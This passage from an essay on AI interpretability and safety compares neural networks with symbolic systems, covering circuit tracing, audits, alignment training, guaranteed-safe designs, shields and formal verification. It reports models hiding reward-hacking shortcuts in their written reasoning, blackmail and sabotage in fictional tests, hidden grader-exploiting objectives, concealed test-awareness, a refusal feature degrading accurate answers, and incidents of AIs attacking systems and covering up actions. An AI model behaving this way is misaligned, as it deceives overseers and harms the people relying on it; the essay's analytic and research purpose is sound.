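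Copying the attention also means the graph can't explain why the network took information from one word and not another, which is sometimes the whole explanation for its answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would cause harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would give.

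They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature so that the network stopped attending to the correct answer. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 percent. They present this as preliminary work, but it is impressive that they traced an unwanted behaviour to a cause inside the network and largely reversed the behaviour.

A logic program of any size would explain a single answer better than a neural network, because its trace is complete and needs no error terms. A Bayesian network that calculates exactly would also be better, but a large one would probably have to approximate, and its tables would then no longer show how it reached its answer. A neuro-symbolic system's trace is exact only from the symbols onwards. These traces, like a circuit graph, would not show what the system will do with the next question.

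### The price of a readable network

Researchers can also train a network to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't need and studied what was left.

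One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections, small enough to follow easily. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text.

Another circuit determined how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimated how deeply the brackets were nested by averaging over the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. People hope readable rules will let them find failures this way, by reading the mechanism before seeing the failure happen.

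On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. But the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as comparable ordinary ones. At that rate, a readable equivalent of a model that cost $1 million to train would cost at least $100 million. The researchers also had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

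No comparable figure exists for the sidelined paradigms, because none of them has matched a neural network at predicting general text. The closest evidence comes from the largest probabilistic circuits, and it is not encouraging. So far, a sparse neural network seems a better way to get a small, readable language model than any of the four older approaches.

### Partial explanations

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where researchers can measure progress on practical tasks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim at fully understanding neural networks, and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey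 attributes this mainly to the urgent need to investigate misbehaviour in present models, so the change doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible, but nobody can count on having one soon.

One of the newer tools translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. The first turns activations into a description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. They train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

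A test of behaviour could easily miss that. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. Simpler tools also have errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a network's middle layers, which averages measurements from many positions in a text. Most of the improvement came from discarding positions so noisy that they corrupted the average. ILP would do better here because a person can read its logical rules without such a tool. Its advantage shrinks if there are so many rules that another program has to summarise them.

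The most realistic test of inspection is to hide a flaw and see whether people find it. In a 2025 test at Anthropic, one group trained a model to exploit mistakes in the program that scored its answers, and four other teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The model had learned 52 bad habits, and each team had to explain the cause of one. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, tests of behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth had access only to the model's answers and failed. In more recent work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents that could read the translated activations sometimes solved the same case without access to the training data.

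Nobody seems to have run a blind audit like this on a large rule base or Bayesian network. A few dozen rules would be easy to audit, but auditors might well also need tools for a rule base the size of XCON's.

### Written reasoning

Current language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it. Among older systems, MYCIN displayed the rule behind each question, and Cyc could print its whole argument. Those printouts recorded the steps that produced the answer, whereas a language model's reasoning is text that the model generates and then uses as further input. This text often affects the answer, and the model may need it as working space on hard problems. But the network also does a huge amount of calculation between words, and the text need not mention any of it.

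Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, which it hadn't used.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could lower its penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

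The model wrote about its shortcuts less, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

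The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and at the end the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

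Written reasoning may become less informative even without this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic wants better ways to monitor activations directly.

A logic-based system would have an advantage here, since its trace can't omit a rule it used. But a penalty on visible signs of bad behaviour could also make learned rules misleading. In the mortgage example, penalising rules that mention race could lead an ILP system to use addresses instead. The pressure to hide bad behaviour would be about the same as in Google's run, but an auditor could still find the address rule.

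### What alignment training achieves

The most detailed recent evidence on steering comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional tests in which an AI agent has a strong goal and a chance to pursue it through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. The researchers trained copies of it on different examples, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), with these results:

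| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the AI behaving well, but training on them barely helped. Examples in which it also explained its values worked much better. The last row is the most surprising, because its examples were ordinary conversations in which the AI advised someone else who faced the dilemma. Training on these conversations improved the model's behaviour as an agent as much as training on the test-like examples did, with 1/28 of the data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal.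 Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act and why).

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

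But training on situations like the test didn't improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on situations close to a test can therefore stop the test from revealing misbehaviour while leaving most of that misbehaviour in place. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude, so some of its good behaviour seems to have been tied to the character of Claude rather than to the model in general.

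Lindsey is less optimistic, writing in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This account is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some kinds of training carry over surprisingly far, mostly in older and smaller models. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they point out that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety.

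A planner with a written goal would be more consistent. If its designers add a constraint against blackmail, the constraint applies whatever the planner's name is and however unfamiliar the situation, provided the planner recognises blackmail. But it would be worse at avoiding harms nobody has listed. The disk planner could not have learned from advice about copyright disputes that it shouldn't erase someone's paper, whereas language models do seem to make such connections.

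A system that learned its goal from judged examples would probably end up with gaps in that goal, as neural networks can. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they were trained on beforehand. The verdicts given to GenEth left similar gaps, but a person could read its principle and see which case was missing. To find the difference between the two language models, people have to use tests or the partial tools described above.

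Known faults in a network are becoming easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and tried each in about 30 minutes on a single chip. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten failures already had public tests, so the result is weak evidence about dangers that nobody can yet measure.

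An engineer could delete a bad rule from a small expert system in less time than that. In a large one like XCON, the engineer would also have to check what else depended on the rule. Nobody has compared the effort of repairing a language model with that of repairing an equally capable explicit system, because no such system exists.

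## Explicit systems built with the help of neural networks

Cyc took about 2,000 person-years because people had to write its rules by hand. Language models can write rules, programs and proofs much faster, so they might supply the labour that the older methods lacked. People would only have to check the results, or have a computer check them.

This can save a lot of work. Theorem, a software verification company, had AI translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from the proof language Rocq into Lean and verify the translation. According to Theorem's *lf-lean*, people spent about two working days on the project, which would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. In a larger project, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean.

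How far people can rely on such work depends on what the network writes. A small program can check a proof and reject it if any step is wrong, so nobody has to trust the network that wrote it. A model of the world is harder to check. A language model might write a model of a hospital that contains only true statements but omits the extra treatment asthmatics get. A proof checker wouldn't detect the omission, so a person would have to notice it.

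### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that would come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Each design has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The *world model* predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
- The *safety specification* defines which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

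The AI can be an unreadable neural network. For example, it might propose a schedule for a power grid, and the verifier would check that the schedule doesn't overload any line in the model of the grid. People would have to understand the model and the specification, but not the network. They wouldn't have to read the proof either, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful AI, and compare the situation to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

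The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. One reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in 10,000, this gives 90 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. To keep the risk over 10,000 steps below one in a million, ε would have to be about one in ten billion, and somebody would have to justify that figure by some means other than the proof.

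Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only carry out a complicated, dangerous plan if it can predict the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. This is a good reason to think such models can exist, but they might be as unreadable as the AI. An AI also needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

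People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in every case. A car's designers, for example, could assume that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to a certain speed. This works less well for an AI that gives advice, because hardly any answer is safe if users might do anything with it.

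Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on the details of human cells. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson similarly argued that a proof about the physical world needs accurate data about its present state as well as its laws, and that nobody can collect such data about a whole human body.

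Dalrymple and colleagues propose some easier targets, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification is a list of forbidden sequences. Biologists can read and extend the list, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, first directed by David Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

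The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had dropped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities by default. The £18 million for that part went to verification tools instead.

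ARIA then cancelled a planned second phase of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. When the programme began, it seemed possible that developers would keep the most dangerous models off the open market, but ARIA now considers this disproved. Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

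ARIA is now giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. The first round of physical projects continues to its scheduled end. One team in that round interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

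ARIA changed the plan for other reasons, so the change isn't evidence that nobody can model the physical world. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. But the programme ends in late 2027, so it may not test the hardest part of the original idea on a large scale.

Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Part of the programme therefore builds tools that help people audit these by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

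### Scientist AI

In a guaranteed safe design, the AI behind the gatekeeper may still have goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing those goals. One part of the proposed system, Scientist AI, would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not choose actions in the world.

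They separate prediction from goals because they see AI agents as the main danger. A system that learns from rewards might seize control of the reward, and one that imitates people might pick up their desire to survive. A pure predictor should do neither, but it could still make other systems safer by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm. People could then block the action if the risk is too high.

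A cautious predictor would average over many theories T:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(harm | action, T)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.95 and implies that a new drug harms one patient in 10,000. A rival theory has a probability of 0.05 and implies that the drug harms one in five. The average risk, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 1 percent, roughly a hundred times what the leading theory implies. If the designers allow a risk of 0.1 percent, this predictor would block the drug, but one that kept only the most probable theory would approve it.

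No computer can consider every theory, so Bengio's earlier work proposed training a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their probability. Dalrymple and colleagues list this among the ways to build a world model. They suggest favouring theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people can read them. The network itself would remain hard to read, though. If it never generated the theory in which the drug is dangerous, the average estimate of risk would be far too low, even if every theory on the list looked sensible.

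The proposal also has problems that don't depend on the network. Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems that act will outcompete systems that only answer questions. Anyone could also turn a good predictor with no goal of its own into an agent that has one, by asking it which of a thousand actions is most likely to make them rich and then carrying out the answer.

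Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted AI forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training on such outcomes could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Designers can instead ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but once people have seen the forecast, designers can't check it against what actually happens.

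Finally, somebody has to identify what corresponds to "harm" in the system's theories, which is the ontology identification problem again. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. The paper is a research plan and doesn't test a complete system, so the case for Scientist AI rests on argument.

### World models written as programs

There is more experimental evidence about explicit world models for games. *WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) used a language model to write a Python program that predicts the effect of each action. The agent plays and compares the predictions with what happened, and the language model corrects the program where they differ. A planner then uses the program to search for actions that lead to a reward.

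The agent was tested on grid puzzles, such as pushing boxes onto targets, and on simulated household tasks. It needed much less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model before every step. It could also adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

An agent in a new environment hasn't seen a reward yet, so its planner has no goal. Tang, Key and Ellis therefore require the program to be optimistic, meaning that it must fit everything seen so far and also include some way of reaching a reward. This gives the agent a reason to explore. It also makes some of the program's rules guesses, and a reader without the agent's records can't tell these from the rules the agent has tested.

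A single program becomes hard to write for a more complicated game. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) uses many small programs instead, each of which predicts one aspect of the game. It multiplies their predictions together:

P(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × … × pₙ^θₙ

where each p is one program's prediction, each θ is a learned weight, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a player is standing on a platform. The gravity program gives a 0.8 chance of falling and 0.2 of staying put, and the platform program gives 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights of 1, the combined chance of falling is 31 percent. If the platform program has a weight of 2, it drops to 5 percent. Someone can understand both programs perfectly and still not know what the model predicts, just as someone who reads a precedent may not know how a case-based system weighs its features.

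This method learned from short demonstrations of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It could score in Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary reinforcement learning agents often never find a reward. But it received a list of objects and their positions rather than raw pixels, so something else had already recognised the player and the ladders.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to turn the rules of board and card games into programs. A standard search method then used each game's program to choose moves. They tested the system on ten games, four of them newly invented, and it matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine.

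These results support the idea that networks can write explicit programs. The programs are ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that language models trained on human code tend to write code that people can read, and they expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. Accuracy is easier to achieve in the games than it usually is, because each game has a fairly short set of exact rules. A program about a hospital would be much longer, and its data would have gaps like the one about asthmatics.

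McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics applies to these programs too, since a language model will naturally call a variable "pedestrian" if the variable is meant to represent one.

### Shields and what they can see

Designers can also let the network propose actions and have a small symbolic program, called a shield, check each one against a written specification. The shield blocks or replaces any action that breaks the specification. Marra and colleagues contrast this with rewards and penalties, which encourage good behaviour but let a system trade it off against other goals. A shield can also work during training, when an agent that learns by trial and error might otherwise do damage.

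A shield has to look ahead. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so a shield that only blocks actions that would hit someone in the next tenth of a second will act too late. The shield has to work out in which situations the car can still avoid a collision, and keep the car in those. Marra and colleagues note that looking further ahead can greatly increase computation.

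The guarantee also depends on what the shield receives from the car's cameras. If the vision network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the shield's input will omit 100 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters. A second sensor with the same error rate could reduce the misses to one in a million, but only if the two fail independently, and fog might make both fail at once. The misses may not be random either, since reasoning shortcuts can make a network misread the same situation every time.

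Some researchers want similar programs to enforce ethical rules. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a very simple one. Each rule has a priority, and the program compares two actions by counting the rules each one breaks, starting with the highest priority. Suppose an attacker asks an assistant where someone is. Telling the truth would break the rule against endangering a life (priority 100), while lying would break the rule on truthfulness (priority 50). The program chooses the lie without needing a special exception. If two actions tie at every level, it reports that its rules don't determine which to choose.

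A few rules can also be strict, so that an action that breaks one ranks below any action that breaks none. In the published example, the rule against discrimination is strict but the rule protecting life isn't, so the program would let someone die rather than save them by a discriminatory act. Few people would want that, and anyone can find the problem by reading a short table and fix it by changing one entry.

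They can't find mistakes in the facts this way. Drechsler and Plump point out that the program has only a label for whether an action "manipulates a person". Something else has to assign that label by interpreting a real conversation. If the label is wrong, the program will decide correctly based on a false description of the situation.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software has little or no such gap between the symbols and the thing they describe. The classic example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. Researchers proved in 2009 that it does what its specification requires, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks in tests on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

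Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned these tests into mathematical claims that a compiled test program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input below 64 megabytes. There are around 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

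EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which would take a person 250 working years to read at ten seconds a line. The small core of the Rocq proof checker verifies the proofs, so nobody has to read them all.

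The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look slightly stronger than it is. The seL4 proof covered everything the kernel was supposed to do, while most of Claude's proofs show only that programs don't fail in certain ways. Claude did prove some stronger results. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian site OpenNET, mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's decompression code follows its published standard. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

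Software is easier to verify than the open world, partly because people designed the computer and published an exact definition of what each instruction does. They therefore have a good world model before they start, whereas nobody has such a definition for the human body or the economy. Some computers are still easier to model than others. The project used RISC-V, which has a simple design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86, a more widely used and notably more difficult design.

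The specification is also unusually short, because everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash. Specifications get harder to write when people ask for more. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. For example, another of Claude's programs runs a subset of the Python language, and Claude proved that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. According to OpenNET, it agreed with the standard version of Python on 99.95 percent of 1.7 million random test programs. The proof did not prevent the remaining 850 or so disagreements, all of which are known edge cases.

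Finally, the people who write a proof about software can decide what it leaves out. These proofs don't cover concurrent programs, libraries loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware, and attackers can exploit such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people have broken into verified systems by interfering with the hardware. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but isn't confident in a system just because it has been verified.

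Another limit applies to software itself. Pérez-Acle's theorem, that no checkable rulebook can approve exactly the safe programs, still holds however clever the AI is. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and do something forbidden if it finds one. Proving this program safe would require proving the conjecture.

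But a gatekeeper can require the AI to attach a proof to each program and refuse any program without one, so it doesn't have to judge every program. This excludes some safe programs, which is acceptable if the AI can usually write another that does the same job. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause trouble, not typical ones.

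Such proofs are useful for controlling AI. They could show that an agent's program never opens a private file, or that the software confining the agent has no memory errors for it to exploit. But they can't show that the agent's emails are honest, because no definition of an instruction set includes honesty.

### What the hybrids can rescue

These hybrids give the strongest support to the premise about capability. A neural network recognises images, follows ordinary language and does most of the writing, so the explicit part only has to plan or check. But the most capable part of the system is still a neural network, so a hybrid isn't the readable replacement for deep learning that MIRI once hoped to build.

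The parts that the network writes are often readable, especially if they are short programs, but people can't follow a whole system of 180 million lines. This hardly matters for proofs, because a program can check them, but it matters a good deal for a world model of that size. A computer can test such a model against past data, but it can't prove that the model includes everything important.

Hybrids do little to support the premise that symbols mean what their names suggest. A shield, a neuro-symbolic car and a specification with learned terms all depend on a network to connect their symbols to things in the world. Exact grounding is available mainly inside computers, where a memory address refers to a single location.

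Goals become easier to specify in one respect, because a specification for a shield can list a few harms to avoid without defining everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a complete account of human wishes as the highest level of specification, and most of their practical examples need far less. But a general assistant would need a definition of "harm", a term they describe as vague, with some cases on which people disagree.

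AI could also suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates lead to different decisions, so that people can choose between them. In GenEth's car example, such a tool might have found the missing case about staying in lane. But an untrustworthy AI could leave out the one case that would make people change the specification, and a proof checker would not catch the omission. Ammann therefore lists as an open question how much help people can get from AI systems whose alignment is uncertain.
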